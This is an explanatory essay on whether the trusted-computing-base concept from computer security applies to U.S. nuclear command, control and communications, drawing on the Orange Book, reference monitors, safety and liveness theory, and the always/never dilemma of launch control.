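# The trusted computing base of nuclear deterrence

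## Nuclear deterrence and the systems it runs on

Nuclear deterrence is the strategy of preventing an attack by making sure that any attacker would face retaliation too destructive to accept. It depends on nuclear weapons and on a large apparatus of sensors, command centres, radio links, computers and trained people, through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their forces. In 2019 Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae described that apparatus with a concept from computer security, the trusted computing base (TCB). A system's TCB is all the components it relies on to enforce its security policy, which states what the system must allow and what it must prevent. The policy can survive the failure of a component outside the TCB, but not of one inside it.

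### Deterrence by retaliation

A state that deters by retaliation must convince the other side beforehand that firing missiles would bring ruin in return, but it does not need to be able to stop those missiles. Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, names two ingredients of deterrence: the capability to threaten what an adversary holds most dear, and a convincing show of willingness to carry out the threat. Both work through the adversary's beliefs. Boulanin (2019) writes in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that, in nuclear strategy, the perception of an enemy's capability matters as much as the capability itself.

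Nuclear deterrence can also be aimed at non-nuclear attacks. U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has the mission of deterring "strategic attack". In the Pentagon's 2024 report on nuclear employment strategy, that term covers any nuclear attack and also a significant non-nuclear attack with "strategic-level effect", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the command.

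A state can defeat a threat of retaliation by destroying the retaliating forces before they can fire, so a deterrent has to survive the first blow. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been hit. If neither of two rivals has a secure second strike, each has a reason to shoot first in a crisis and knows that the other does too. The United States protects its second strike by spreading its weapons over three kinds of launcher, known as the "triad". In 2019 Larsen counted about 66 bombers, 400 land-based intercontinental missiles and 14 submarines with ballistic missiles. An unexpected technical advance might threaten one of the three, but would be unlikely to threaten all of them at once.

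Deterrence requires more than weapons that can survive an attack. A missile crew needs an order it accepts as genuine before it can launch, and a leader has no grounds to give that order without knowing that an attack has happened or is under way. Harvey (2024) describes the necessary steps in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*. Sensors and analysts must detect the attack and identify its type, the president and senior advisers must confer, and the president's decision must reach the forces as an authenticated message. Someone must then keep control of whatever forces survive.

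Each step depends on the one before, so a break anywhere can leave the weapons idle. A submarine hidden in the ocean may be safe, but it adds little to deterrence if no order can reach it and the adversary knows this. Larsen says the weapons "won't work" without a secure system to get the orders to them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* states as American policy that the deterrent is "only as effective as" the command and control network behind it. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025), one senator called that network "the fourth leg of the triad".

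Short warning times make the chain harder to keep intact. A land-based missile can fly between continents in less than thirty minutes, so a president who wants to respond before impact has to receive the warning, confer and send the order within that time. A president who chooses to absorb the attack first has more time, but the network then has to carry orders after nuclear explosions have destroyed parts of it.

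### What NC3 does

The American name for this network is nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines it as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make informed, executable nuclear decisions. The Department of Defense likewise lists personnel and procedures as elements of NC3, along with facilities, equipment and communications, so NC3 includes maintenance technicians and checklists as well as satellites.

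The Pentagon divides the work of NC3 into five functions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) already listed them. The descriptions below condense the official definitions in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019).

| Function | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
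| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about friendly forces, adversary forces and world events | An infrared satellite picks up the heat of a missile launch |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Staff officers prepare strike options in peacetime, to save time in a crisis |
| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting on whether to use or move nuclear weapons | The president and senior advisers confer over an emergency link |
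| Force direction | Preparing, authenticating and sending out decisions to fire, stop, destroy or disable | A command post transmits a launch order to a submarine |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces | A commander orders bombers to disperse |

Larsen reduces the five functions to understanding the situation, deciding what to do, and doing it. Cortino and Murphy expect the functions to overlap in a crisis, as leaders and operators work under time pressure and try to reconcile conflicting inputs. The functions also share hardware. For example, one type of American command aircraft can stand in for a command centre on the ground, relay orders to submarines and launch land-based missiles.

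Avin and Amadae use a longer abbreviation, NC4ISR. It covers NC3, the computers that support it (the fourth C), and the systems that gather information for it through intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

How much the term NC4ISR adds to NC3 depends on how NC3 is defined. The definition in American joint doctrine, which the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* reproduces, already includes attack warning, conferencing and reconnaissance, so NC4ISR mostly makes explicit what that definition already covers. The Air Force also uses NC3 in a much narrower sense. The NC3 "weapon system" it manages consists of radios, terminals, and messaging and conferencing equipment. The Air Force excludes early warning radars and planning systems from it and classes communications satellites as "external dependencies", while acknowledging that nuclear command needs equipment beyond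 this list. An office can have good budget and maintenance reasons for drawing the boundary there, but the boundary only shows who is responsible for a component. Components outside it may be just as necessary to a launch decision.

### The size of the American system

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3, updated in January of that year, puts the American architecture at "what some estimate as 250" individual systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In May 2025, the same sentence in the *Defense Primer* (2025) gave the figure as 204, and by August the Service had raised it to 250. The Pentagon is unlikely to have added 46 nuclear command systems in fifteen weeks, so the change probably reflects a different way of counting. Larsen, writing in 2019, gave a figure of "as many as 160" and added that it depended on whom one asked and how they counted. These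 figures suggest that the system has a few hundred major parts and that outsiders have no agreed list of them.

Cortino and Murphy sort these parts into four groups:

- Sensors, on satellites and on the ground, detect missile launches and track the missiles.
- Communications carry data and orders over land lines, undersea cables, radio and satellite links.
- Command posts, some fixed and some mobile, give leaders and commanders a place from which to follow events and issue orders.
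- Forces are the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles whose crews receive the orders.

The last group is a borderline case. Elsewhere in the same primer, Cortino and Murphy list the four main subsystems as early warning systems, facilities, communication links and command posts, and do not mention the weapons. A submarine's radio receiver belongs to NC3 under either version, but whether its missiles do is a matter of convention.

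The Department of Defense also describes the architecture in two layers. One handles everyday command of the forces. The other, the "thin-line", must keep the president connected to senior military commanders through every kind of threat, including nuclear attack. Therefore, only some of the few hundred systems have to work during a nuclear attack.

Nobody designed all of this at once. The oldest part is a chain of radars across the far north of North America, which the United States and Canada began building in 1955 to warn of Soviet bombers. For decades afterwards the armed services added systems as needs arose, often with little regard for one another. Larsen calls the result a "spaghetti bowl" that no rational analyst would have created, although each part met a real need. The Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernising these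 systems will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

Even General John Hyten, then the head of STRATCOM, said in January 2019 that he was confident the system worked but did not understand why or how, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01 Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing*. He told Congress that he had never lost connectivity with the nuclear force in his 27 months of command. That is good evidence that the system is reliable in peacetime, but weaker evidence that it would work in wartime or against an adversary who has found a flaw and is waiting to exploit it.

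### Avin and Amadae's claim

When a commander can't fully explain why a system works, it is natural to ask which parts the system cannot do without. Computer security engineers have a method for asking this, which Avin and Amadae (2019) borrowed in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*. Their essay is a chapter in a volume that Boulanin edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which published it in May 2019. In a note, they thank the participants in "Plutonium, Silicon and Carbon", a workshop that the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held in September 2018.

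They take their definition from a US Department of Defense standard of 1985, which engineers call the Orange Book. In that standard, a computer system's TCB is "the totality of protection mechanisms" inside it that are responsible for enforcing a security policy. They then propose a policy for nuclear deterrence, which "presumably" has three clauses:

- (a) Authorised personnel can always detect threats that call for a nuclear response. This is the detection requirement.
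- (b) Authorised personnel can always launch such a response. This is the launch requirement.
- (c) Unauthorised personnel can never launch nuclear weapons. This is the no-unauthorised-launch requirement.

From this they conclude that the TCB of nuclear deterrence would include, "at a minimum", all critical NC4ISR systems. By "critical" they mean systems whose malfunction or compromise would undermine a, b and c. Misbehaviour is a compromise if an adversary causes it and a malfunction otherwise.

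The wording "a, b and c" is best read as including any system whose failure undermines at least one of the three requirements. Taken literally, it would include only systems whose failure undermines all three, and hardly any would qualify. A blinded warning satellite, for example, damages detection but gives no unauthorised person the means to launch.

Avin and Amadae observed that most writing on machine learning and nuclear risk had dealt with what they call first-order effects, which arise when a state puts the technology into nuclear command and control or into the weapons' delivery systems. Other chapters of the SIPRI volume fit that description fairly well, with sections on command and control and on delivery, though some also discuss conventional forces. Avin and Amadae were interested in more peripheral systems, such as the simulators that planners use to test strategies. They reasoned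 that awareness of the danger had already improved security in the core of NC3 and created some reluctance to introduce machine learning there. The periphery had less of this protection and was more likely to take up the new technology. The TCB suits this argument because it sorts components by what happens when they fail, so it can include systems with no nuclear label.

The Orange Book definition of a trusted computing base concerns protection mechanisms within a computer system, whereas NC4ISR is a collection of many systems and the people who run them, so it is unclear how much of the term's meaning still applies. The claim also uses the words "critical" and "at a minimum" to set a minimum for what belongs in the trusted computing base, but it doesn't specify which satellites, suppliers or staff that includes.

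Avin and Amadae define critical systems by the damage their failure would do to the three requirements, so a critical system's failure undermines those requirements by definition. It may not weaken deterrence, because deterrence depends on what an adversary believes and dares to do, and an adversary may not know of a flaw or may not trust it enough to risk exploiting it. Avin and Amadae concede that it is not always easy to trace a path from one compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch. They hold that machine learning expands existing threats rather than creating wholly new categories of them. The open questions are how much machine learning adds to the list of things a state must trust, and whether engineers can check a learned component as thoroughly as they check ordinary software.

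## What a trusted computing base is

### The reference monitor

The idea began with a problem the US Air Force faced around 1970. Computers were expensive, so the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same machine. Guards and locked rooms kept outsiders away, but they could not stop a legitimate user from writing a program to read other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented a solution from a panel of specialists the Air Force had consulted. The commands that supplied requirements for the study included Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, and NORAD, which watched for attacks on North America.

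The panel did not believe testing alone could make a system secure. "Tiger teams" of testers had tried to break into existing systems, and every attempt that the panel knew of had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would have proved little, since the next team might find a flaw the last one had missed. The panel wanted a design whose security could be demonstrated by analysis.

Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempted action against the policy and blocks those not allowed. The policy is like a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, program or device. Each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. When a program tries to open a file, the monitor looks up the matching cell and allows or blocks the action.

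Anderson made three demands on any real mechanism that does this job:

- It must be tamperproof. This rules out a monitor that keeps its table of permissions where an ordinary program can alter it, since a user could then grant himself access to anything.
- The system must invoke it every time. This rules out back routes to the data and privileged programs that skip the check. If a system does exempt some programs, Anderson counted them as part of the security apparatus and required them to be tamperproof and fully analysable too.
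- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. This rules out a monitor so large that nobody can establish that it works in every case, even if it happens to have no flaws.

Anderson applied the demands to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. A hardware check confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call on GCOS III, most of which ran with that check switched off, so the system did not always invoke it. GCOS III could not meet the demands as the monitor itself either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, the Pentagon used a modified version of GCOS III on the mainframes it bought for its worldwide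 command and control system.

### From the reference monitor to the TCB

Seven years later, Nibaldi's *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (1979) defined a TCB as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". Nibaldi was working at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that advised the Air Force, and she treated the TCB as a working implementation of Anderson's reference monitor. She explained that if the TCB contains everything that enforces the policy, then proving that the TCB works also proves that the rest of the system cannot break the policy, so nobody has to examine the rest.

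Nibaldi's TCB includes some programs that are allowed to break the general rules. For example, a computer may block users from copying secret text into an unclassified file, but an official sometimes needs to declassify a document. The program that lets the official do so belongs in the TCB, because a fault in it could release any secret text.

The Department of Defense (1985) centred the Orange Book, its standard for evaluating commercial computers, on the TCB. It first issued the standard in 1983. The standard has seven classes, from D for minimal protection to A1 for systems with a formally verified design. The full definition of a TCB covers hardware, firmware (software stored permanently in a device) and software. The TCB can range from a small kernel in the operating system to the entire computer system. Any system that enforces a policy therefore has a TCB, even if its designers never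 defined its boundary.

Section 6.3 requires designers to build the TCB so that the elements they exclude from it "need not be trusted to maintain protection". To exclude a component, designers have to show that the policy would still hold if the component did the worst thing it is able to do. This applies even to components whose jobs have nothing to do with security.

The rule also must apply to all the excluded components together. Suppose a computer keeps two copies of its permissions table and switches to the second if the first becomes corrupt. Either copy can fail harmlessly on its own, so a designer who considered them one at a time would exclude both. The policy would then depend on two components that nobody was checking.

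The Department of Defense warned in the same section that it is harder to be confident in a TCB with more code, partly because there are more places for a flaw to matter. The department was especially doubtful about systems to which engineers had added security late. The TCB of such a system tends to spread over most of it, so evaluators have to rely on tests, which can't be exhaustive for something as complex as a computer. The department confined these systems to its lower classes. For the two highest classes, it required designers to remove from the TCB any module that was not critical to protection.

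By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation in the Orange Book's top three classes. Lipner attributes the low number largely to weak demand. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the decade.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In "trusted computing base", the word "trusted" describes dependence, whereas in ordinary speech it is praise. A component is trusted if its failure can break the policy, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will not fail. GCOS III was trusted because the secrecy of every file on the machine depended on it, but the successful break-ins showed that it was not trustworthy. A thoroughly tested calculator program on the same machine might be trustworthy without being trusted.

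The Department of Defense did not distinguish between the two meanings of "trusted". Its glossary defines a "trusted computer system" as one with sufficient integrity measures to process information of several classifications at once, which makes "trusted" sound like a rating the system has earned. Avin and Amadae's claim uses the word only in the sense of dependence. Placing a warning satellite in the TCB of nuclear deterrence means claiming that a great deal depends on it, regardless of how well its engineers built it.

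When a component is trusted but not trustworthy, engineers can either collect better evidence about it or redesign the system so that less depends on it.

### A bank vault

Whether a component belongs to the TCB depends on the policy, as the example of a bank vault shows. The vault has steel walls and a heavy door. An electronic lock draws back the bolt if someone types the right code on a keypad and the clock shows a time within opening hours. A battery powers the lock, and if the battery goes flat, the bolt stays shut. A camera films the door for the bank's records and has no connection to the lock.

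The bank's policy might be that no one opens the vault at night, even by cutting through a wall, or that staff can always open it by day.

| Component | "No one opens it at night" | "Staff can always open it by day" |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | In the TCB: a faulty lock could draw back the bolt at midnight | In the TCB: the lock could jam |
| Clock | In the TCB: if it is twelve hours slow, anyone with the code can get in at midnight | In the TCB: the same error shuts staff out at noon |
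| Steel walls | In the TCB: a thief could cut through a weak wall | Outside: a hole in the wall does not stop staff using the door |
| Keypad | Outside: the lock refuses even the right code at night | In the TCB: staff cannot enter the code on a dead keypad |
| Battery | Outside: a flat battery leaves the bolt shut | In the TCB: a flat battery leaves the bolt shut |
| Camera | Outside: it only records | Outside: it only records |

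The lock and the clock are on both lists, but the walls matter only at night, and the keypad and battery only by day. A bank that wants both policies has to trust everything except the camera. If the bank added a policy that it can always find out who opened the vault, it would have to trust the camera too.

A change in design can also change which components are on each list, even if the policy stays the same. If the bank replaces the keypad with face recognition that uses the camera, staff can't get in by day without a working camera, so the camera joins the daytime list. If engineers rebuild the lock so that the bolt retracts when the power fails, the battery moves from the daytime list to the night-time one. With a single bolt and no other source of power, no design keeps the battery off both lists, because a flat battery must leave the bolt either open or shut.

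### How the TCB differs from similar ideas

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can interact with it. The malicious user in Anderson's report writes a program and runs it on the shared computer, so that program is part of the attack surface and entirely under the attacker's control. If the reference monitor works, the program is still outside the TCB, because nothing the program does can break the policy.

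A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops a system from working. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM* (Borja, 2020) describes an example from the American land-based missile force. On 23 October 2010, five launch control centres in Wyoming lost contact with all fifty of their missiles for just under an hour. One analysis traced the fault to a badly seated circuit card in one centre's computer, which had jammed the channel that all five centres shared.

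A component can belong to the TCB without being a single point of failure. The United States can send a president's launch order to its missile crews over separate telephone, satellite and radio networks. Any one network can fail without stopping the order, but the order would not get through if they all failed, so they all belong to the TCB for the launch requirement.

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or cause other serious harm. The United States keeps its land-based missiles aimed at the open ocean so that one launched by accident would not hit another country. This default target is safety-critical because a wrong setting could turn an accident into a catastrophe. But it is outside the TCB if the policy is Avin and Amadae's three requirements. A wrong default does not hide an attack or let an unauthorised person launch, and crews specify the real target when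 they carry out an order.

Critical infrastructure is a broader term that covers the services a country's economy and daily life depend on. Borja mentions the WannaCry attack, in which malicious software disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Hospitals are critical infrastructure, but a state can detect a missile attack and respond while its hospital computers are down.

### Objections to the nuclear use of the term

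The Orange Book, a Department of Defense standard, described a secure system as one that controls who can read, write, create or delete information. Nuclear deterrence involves much more than that. Critics found the standard narrow even for ordinary computing. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticised it for stressing the control of disclosure while paying too little attention to the integrity of information and giving little guidance on networks. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that he and his colleagues explicitly aimed the Orange Book's classes at standalone computers, although many of them thought the principles would also hold for networks.

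Another objection is that the definition of a TCB leaves out people. It covers hardware, firmware and software, and Nibaldi explicitly left personnel, physical and communications security to other documents. The Department of Defense came closer to including people when it acknowledged that a TCB can enforce a policy only if administrators enter the right settings, such as each user's clearance. An administrator who enters the wrong clearance can break the policy, so by the exclusion rule that person should be inside the TCB. The omission matters more in nuclear command, where officers authenticate launch orders and carry them out.

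The most serious objection concerns availability, meaning that a system responds when authorised people need it. Avin and Amadae's detection and launch requirements are both availability requirements. The Orange Book barely covers the subject, though one testing clause requires evaluators to check that an unauthorised program can't stop the TCB responding to other users. Nibaldi recognised that a policy might address denial of service, but conceded that her four example policies did not specifically do so. A reference monitor only blocks actions, so it cannot ensure that a warning arrives.

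Section 6.3 of the Orange Book briefly covers embedded systems, which are computers built into larger equipment. The Department of Defense observed that the security policy for these systems may concern things that have meaning for the application but not for the operating system. The TCB then includes any application software essential to the policy. In a military message terminal, for instance, the policy might concern launch orders, and the TCB would include the program that checks whether an order is genuine. The department thought its lists of security features might need reinterpreting for embedded systems, but that its requirements for evidence would apply unchanged.

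In 1982, while the standard was still in draft, its drafters also gave examples of systems that might fit each class. Lipner reports that the candidates for the highest class included communications processors for SACDIN, a data network for Strategic Air Command. The concept is therefore more closely related to nuclear command than its usual association with office computers suggests. But neither the SACDIN example nor the passage on embedded systems deals with people or availability.

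Borja offers a better answer on availability. She assesses the American missile force using principles from computer security and dependable computing, a field that studies failures whether or not an attacker causes them. Because details of the force's cyber defences are secret, she looks for public evidence that its managers pursue six properties: confidentiality, integrity, availability, reliability, safety and maintainability. For integrity, she notes that launching a missile takes many separate codes and that the crews do not hold them all. For availability, she cites the several networks for launch orders and the ability of one control centre to take over another's missiles.

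She finds that these properties can conflict. Maintenance teams fit physical devices to a missile to prevent a launch while they work on it. The force would be safer if the devices always stayed in place, but teams would then have to drive to scattered silos and remove them before anyone could fire, which would take minutes to hours. As with the vault's battery, a device that protects one requirement puts another at risk.

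The loss of contact in 2010 also shows how one component can serve opposing requirements. The circuit card helped both to carry orders and to prevent unauthorised launch. During the fault, the missiles could still have received a launch order by radio from an airborne control centre, but the centres on the ground could not send the continuous signal that normally blocks launch commands from the air. No attacker was involved. The Air Force had traced similar trouble to a loose card in 1998, but some of the remedies that investigators recommended then were never put in place.

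Borja's study gives only limited support to Avin and Amadae. She cautions that good physical security does not prove good cybersecurity, and she bases her argument on dependable computing, not on the idea of a TCB. She does show that an analyst can apply engineering principles for computers to a nuclear force, including availability, which the Orange Book neglected.

The exclusion rule applies fairly easily to nuclear forces, because one can ask of any component, whether or not it is part of a computer, if the policy would still hold however badly that component behaved. Anderson's requirement of smallness does not apply as easily, because NC3 is too large and piecemeal for anyone to analyse completely. In Orange Book terms, it resembles the computers to which security was added late and whose TCB covers most of the machine. Avin and Amadae's claim is therefore more convincing as a list of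 what deterrence depends on than as a description of a mechanism that anyone has designed to enforce it.

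## The security policy of nuclear deterrence

A security policy is useful only if people can tell when something has broken it. Avin and Amadae state their three requirements in a single sentence and leave open who counts as authorised, which threats call for a nuclear response, and how fast "always" has to be. The answers affect which components belong in the TCB.

### The three requirements in detail

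The detection requirement is that authorised people can always detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response. Most of these people are analysts who watch satellite and radar data and officers who pass on what they find, rather than leaders. It is harder to define what counts as a threat. A missile attack is the obvious case, but in 2018 the US government also threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2018) described this as an unwelcome departure and the first known explicit American threat of its kind. A state with such a policy also has to detect intruders in its own warning computers. Infrared satellites cannot do this, so the tools that monitor those computers for intrusion become part of the TCB for detection.

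Noticing a launch may not be enough either. Harvey lists questions that a president would ask in a limited nuclear conflict, including whether the attack was accidental, unauthorised or deliberate. He also describes the Cold War scenario that most worried planners, in which a quiet submarine near the east coast fired a low-flying cruise missile at Washington with little or no warning. Harvey says that "we never adequately solved this problem". If "always" is taken literally, the United States has never met the detection requirement, so the word is better read as a design goal for a stated list of attacks.

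The launch requirement is that authorised people can always launch a nuclear response. In the United States, only the president can authorise one, and the crews are authorised to act on that order. In a war, the president's authority may change hands. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe the legal line of succession, which runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. They doubt that more than a handful of these officials would be ready to manage a nuclear war. An alternative is to pass military command to the secretary of defense and then to the next most senior officer, but that could produce "multiple presidents" if contact with a missing official was restored and then lost again. The network must therefore track who holds authority as well as carry that person's orders.

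How quickly the order must arrive depends on whether the president wants to fire before the enemy's missiles land or after. Harvey says that satellites detect a launch within minutes and that radars confirm it 10 to 20 minutes after launch. If the president waits for both, roughly 10 to 20 minutes of the half-hour flight remain to confer, decide and launch the land-based missiles before warheads hit them. A backup transmitter that takes an hour to set up would be too slow for that, but it may be essential if the president retaliates after the attack.

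The no-unauthorised-launch requirement is that unauthorised people can never launch nuclear weapons. This wording attaches authority to people, so a missile officer who fired without orders might seem to comply, because the officer is authorised personnel in the ordinary sense. Avin and Amadae can hardly have meant that. Cortino and Murphy avoid the problem by attaching authority to the launch, requiring that no weapon be launched without presidential authority. Under that wording, an officer is unauthorised to launch without a valid order, whatever the officer's rank or clearance.

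With these points settled, the policy reads as follows:

- Detection: if a threat of a listed kind begins, the people responsible have a usable report of it within a set time.
- Launch: if someone with authority orders a nuclear response, the forces carry it out within a set time.
- No unauthorised launch: the forces launch nothing unless someone with authority has ordered it.

### The always/never dilemma

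Nuclear planners had a similar rule long before anyone applied the idea of a TCB to their work. Early in the nuclear age, political leaders demanded that the weapons always be available, even after a surprise attack, and never be used by accident or without proper authorisation. Many measures that helped with one demand created risks for the other, a problem Feaver and Geers call the "always-never dilemma". Leaders also wanted much tighter civilian control than they had over conventional weapons. Feaver and Geers treat this as a third demand that can make the other two harder to reconcile.

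Officials call the two halves of the rule positive control and negative control. Positive control is the assurance that the forces will act when a legitimate leader orders it, which corresponds to the launch requirement and to "always". Negative control is the assurance that they will not act otherwise, which corresponds to the no-unauthorised-launch requirement and to "never".

Avin and Amadae's policy differs from the always/never rule in two ways. The always/never rule assumes that a leader has already decided, so it has no separate clause for warning. Avin and Amadae added one, which explicitly brings satellites, radars and analysts into the policy. But their "never" is narrower than the traditional one because it leaves out accidents.

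The two halves of the policy conflict over how ready the weapons should be. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) contrasts preparing an arsenal for conflict with putting up barriers against unwanted use. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) explains that weapons ready for immediate use are more likely to be used by mistake, while weapons kept behind many safeguards and disconnected from the command network are more likely to be lost or disabled before anyone can use them.

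### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists draw the distinction between "never" and "always" more exactly. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of acceptable runs.

A safety property rules out some "bad thing". A run that breaks the property does so at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation could turn into a run in P. "Safety" is a technical term here and does not refer especially to accidents.

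A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happen. No matter how a run begins, the good thing can still happen later. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued into a run in P.

The requirement against unauthorised launch is a safety property. If a missile leaves its silo without a valid order, the breach occurs at that moment and no later event undoes it. Without a deadline, the launch requirement would be a liveness property, requiring only that the forces eventually carry out every valid order. A delay of an hour or a week would not breach it, because the launch could still come.

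Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. In outline, their proof starts with any property P and adds every run whose finite beginnings are all beginnings of runs in P. The enlarged set, Q, is a safety property. Let L be the set of all runs except the ones just added, so that the runs in both Q and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can continue into a run in L. If the beginning can continue into a run in P, that run is also in L. If it cannot, all its continuations lie outside Q and are therefore in L. So any policy about how a system runs splits into a "never" part and an "eventually" part, although one of them may be trivial.

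### What blocking can enforce

The two kinds of property need different enforcement mechanisms. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studied monitors, such as the reference monitor, that watch a system step by step and halt it when its next step would break the policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, because a monitor has to decide without knowing what the system will do later. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) had reached a similar conclusion about security kernels, the small trusted cores of some operating systems. They can guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something it should not.

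A mechanism of this kind can help enforce "never". It compares each attempted launch with the orders it has received and blocks the launch if none matches. But it can only block actions, so it cannot make a launch order arrive when the radio link to a submarine is down.

In Schneider's example from commerce, a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this policy, but the seller can satisfy it by doing nothing. The stronger policy, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property, so no monitor can enforce it. Similarly, a nuclear force that could never launch anything would perfectly satisfy the no-unauthorised-launch requirement but deter nobody.

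Real launch orders have deadlines, which complicates the classification. "The forces carry out every valid order within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be repaired, but a monitor cannot enforce it. Schneider makes this point about a definition of availability under which nobody may go without a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. He classes it as a safety property and shows that no monitor can enforce it, since "the passage of time cannot be stopped". If the limit were a number of execution steps, a monitor could enforce it by halting the system before it used them up. That would not help in a war, because incoming missiles would keep flying while the command computer was halted.

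Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, developed this point into a general test. They separate the actions that a monitor can block from those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a policy only if every breach comes from an action it can block. One of their example policies forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until it has counted enough ticks. Another requires the system to deliver within three time units of any request. A monitor cannot enforce this policy, because the breach comes with the fourth tick, which it can observe but not block.

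An unauthorised launch is like the forbidden login because both are acts that a mechanism can block. A launch order or a warning that arrives too late is like the missed delivery. For a warning, the attacker also chooses when the time limit starts.

Some mechanisms can insert actions as well as block them. Basin and colleagues mention research on monitors that do this, and a network does something similar when it resends an unacknowledged order by another route. The second message still needs a working route, so engineers pursue "always" largely through spare equipment. Harvey gives as a design principle that the president should have two survivable, physically distinct links to the forces. In principle, a fairly small mechanism close to the weapon, together with whatever shows that an order is genuine, could enforce "never", but "always" depends on the whole chain from the sensor to the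 submarine. Most of the TCB of nuclear deterrence is therefore there because of the detection and launch requirements.

### Coded locks and the two-person rule

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming it without the right code. Feaver and Geers say such devices separate "possession from usability". They serve the no-unauthorised-launch requirement because neither a thief nor a crew that decides to fire on its own can use the weapon.

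The same lock can also prevent an authorized launch. A crew with a valid order still needs the code, and cannot fire the weapon if an attack has destroyed the headquarters that holds it. The TCB for launch therefore includes the people and links that deliver codes. The lock itself is in the TCB for both requirements, since it can fail open or fail shut. If a president has delegated launch authority in advance, the commander who receives it must already hold everything needed to fire, so the lock no longer restrains that commander.

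The two-person rule forbids anyone to work on a nuclear warhead alone. In the American forces, according to Harvey, it applies to any logistics, maintenance or operational activity involving warheads. Avin and Amadae point out that if arming a weapon takes two people acting at once, an attacker has to compromise two insiders instead of one. The rule therefore supports the no-unauthorised-launch requirement, but applying it to launching makes the launch requirement harder to meet, because either person can stop a valid launch by refusing, collapsing or dying.

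To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that each person has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to join an unauthorised launch and a 1 per cent chance of failing to act on a valid order, and that people behave independently.

| Who must act | Chance that an unauthorised launch is possible | Chance that a valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 1% |
| Both members of a pair | 0.01% | 1.99% |
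| Any two of three people | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Pairing people makes an unauthorised launch a hundred times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that a valid order fails. Adding a third person makes both failures less likely than with a lone operator, although it triples the chance of collusion compared with a strict pair. The conflict between "always" and "never" is therefore sharpest when a state has a fixed number of people and machines, and the state can ease it by paying for more. Lindsay notes that redundancy is expensive and often gives human organisations more to process. These comparisons also assume that people fail independently, which makes pairs look better than they are, because one convincing forged order could deceive both officers.

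The rule covers the people who carry out a decision to launch but not the decision itself. Harvey writes that the president has "sole authority", and no second person has to agree.

### Launching on a false warning

A state can start a nuclear war by mistake without violating either the launch requirement or the no-unauthorised-launch requirement. Suppose that the warning system reports hundreds of incoming missiles when there are none, as has happened more than once, but this time the president believes the report and orders retaliation. The crews check that the order is genuine and launch the missiles on time. The launch requirement is met because an authorised leader ordered a launch and got it, and the no-unauthorised-launch requirement is met because nobody acted without authority.

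Whether the policy rules out launching on a false alarm depends on how one reads the requirement that people can always detect a real threat. On a narrow reading, only a missed attack violates it, so a system that raised the alarm every minute would meet it. The requirement limits false negatives but not false positives. On this reading, the policy needs a fourth requirement, for example that the forces never launch in response to an attack that is not happening.

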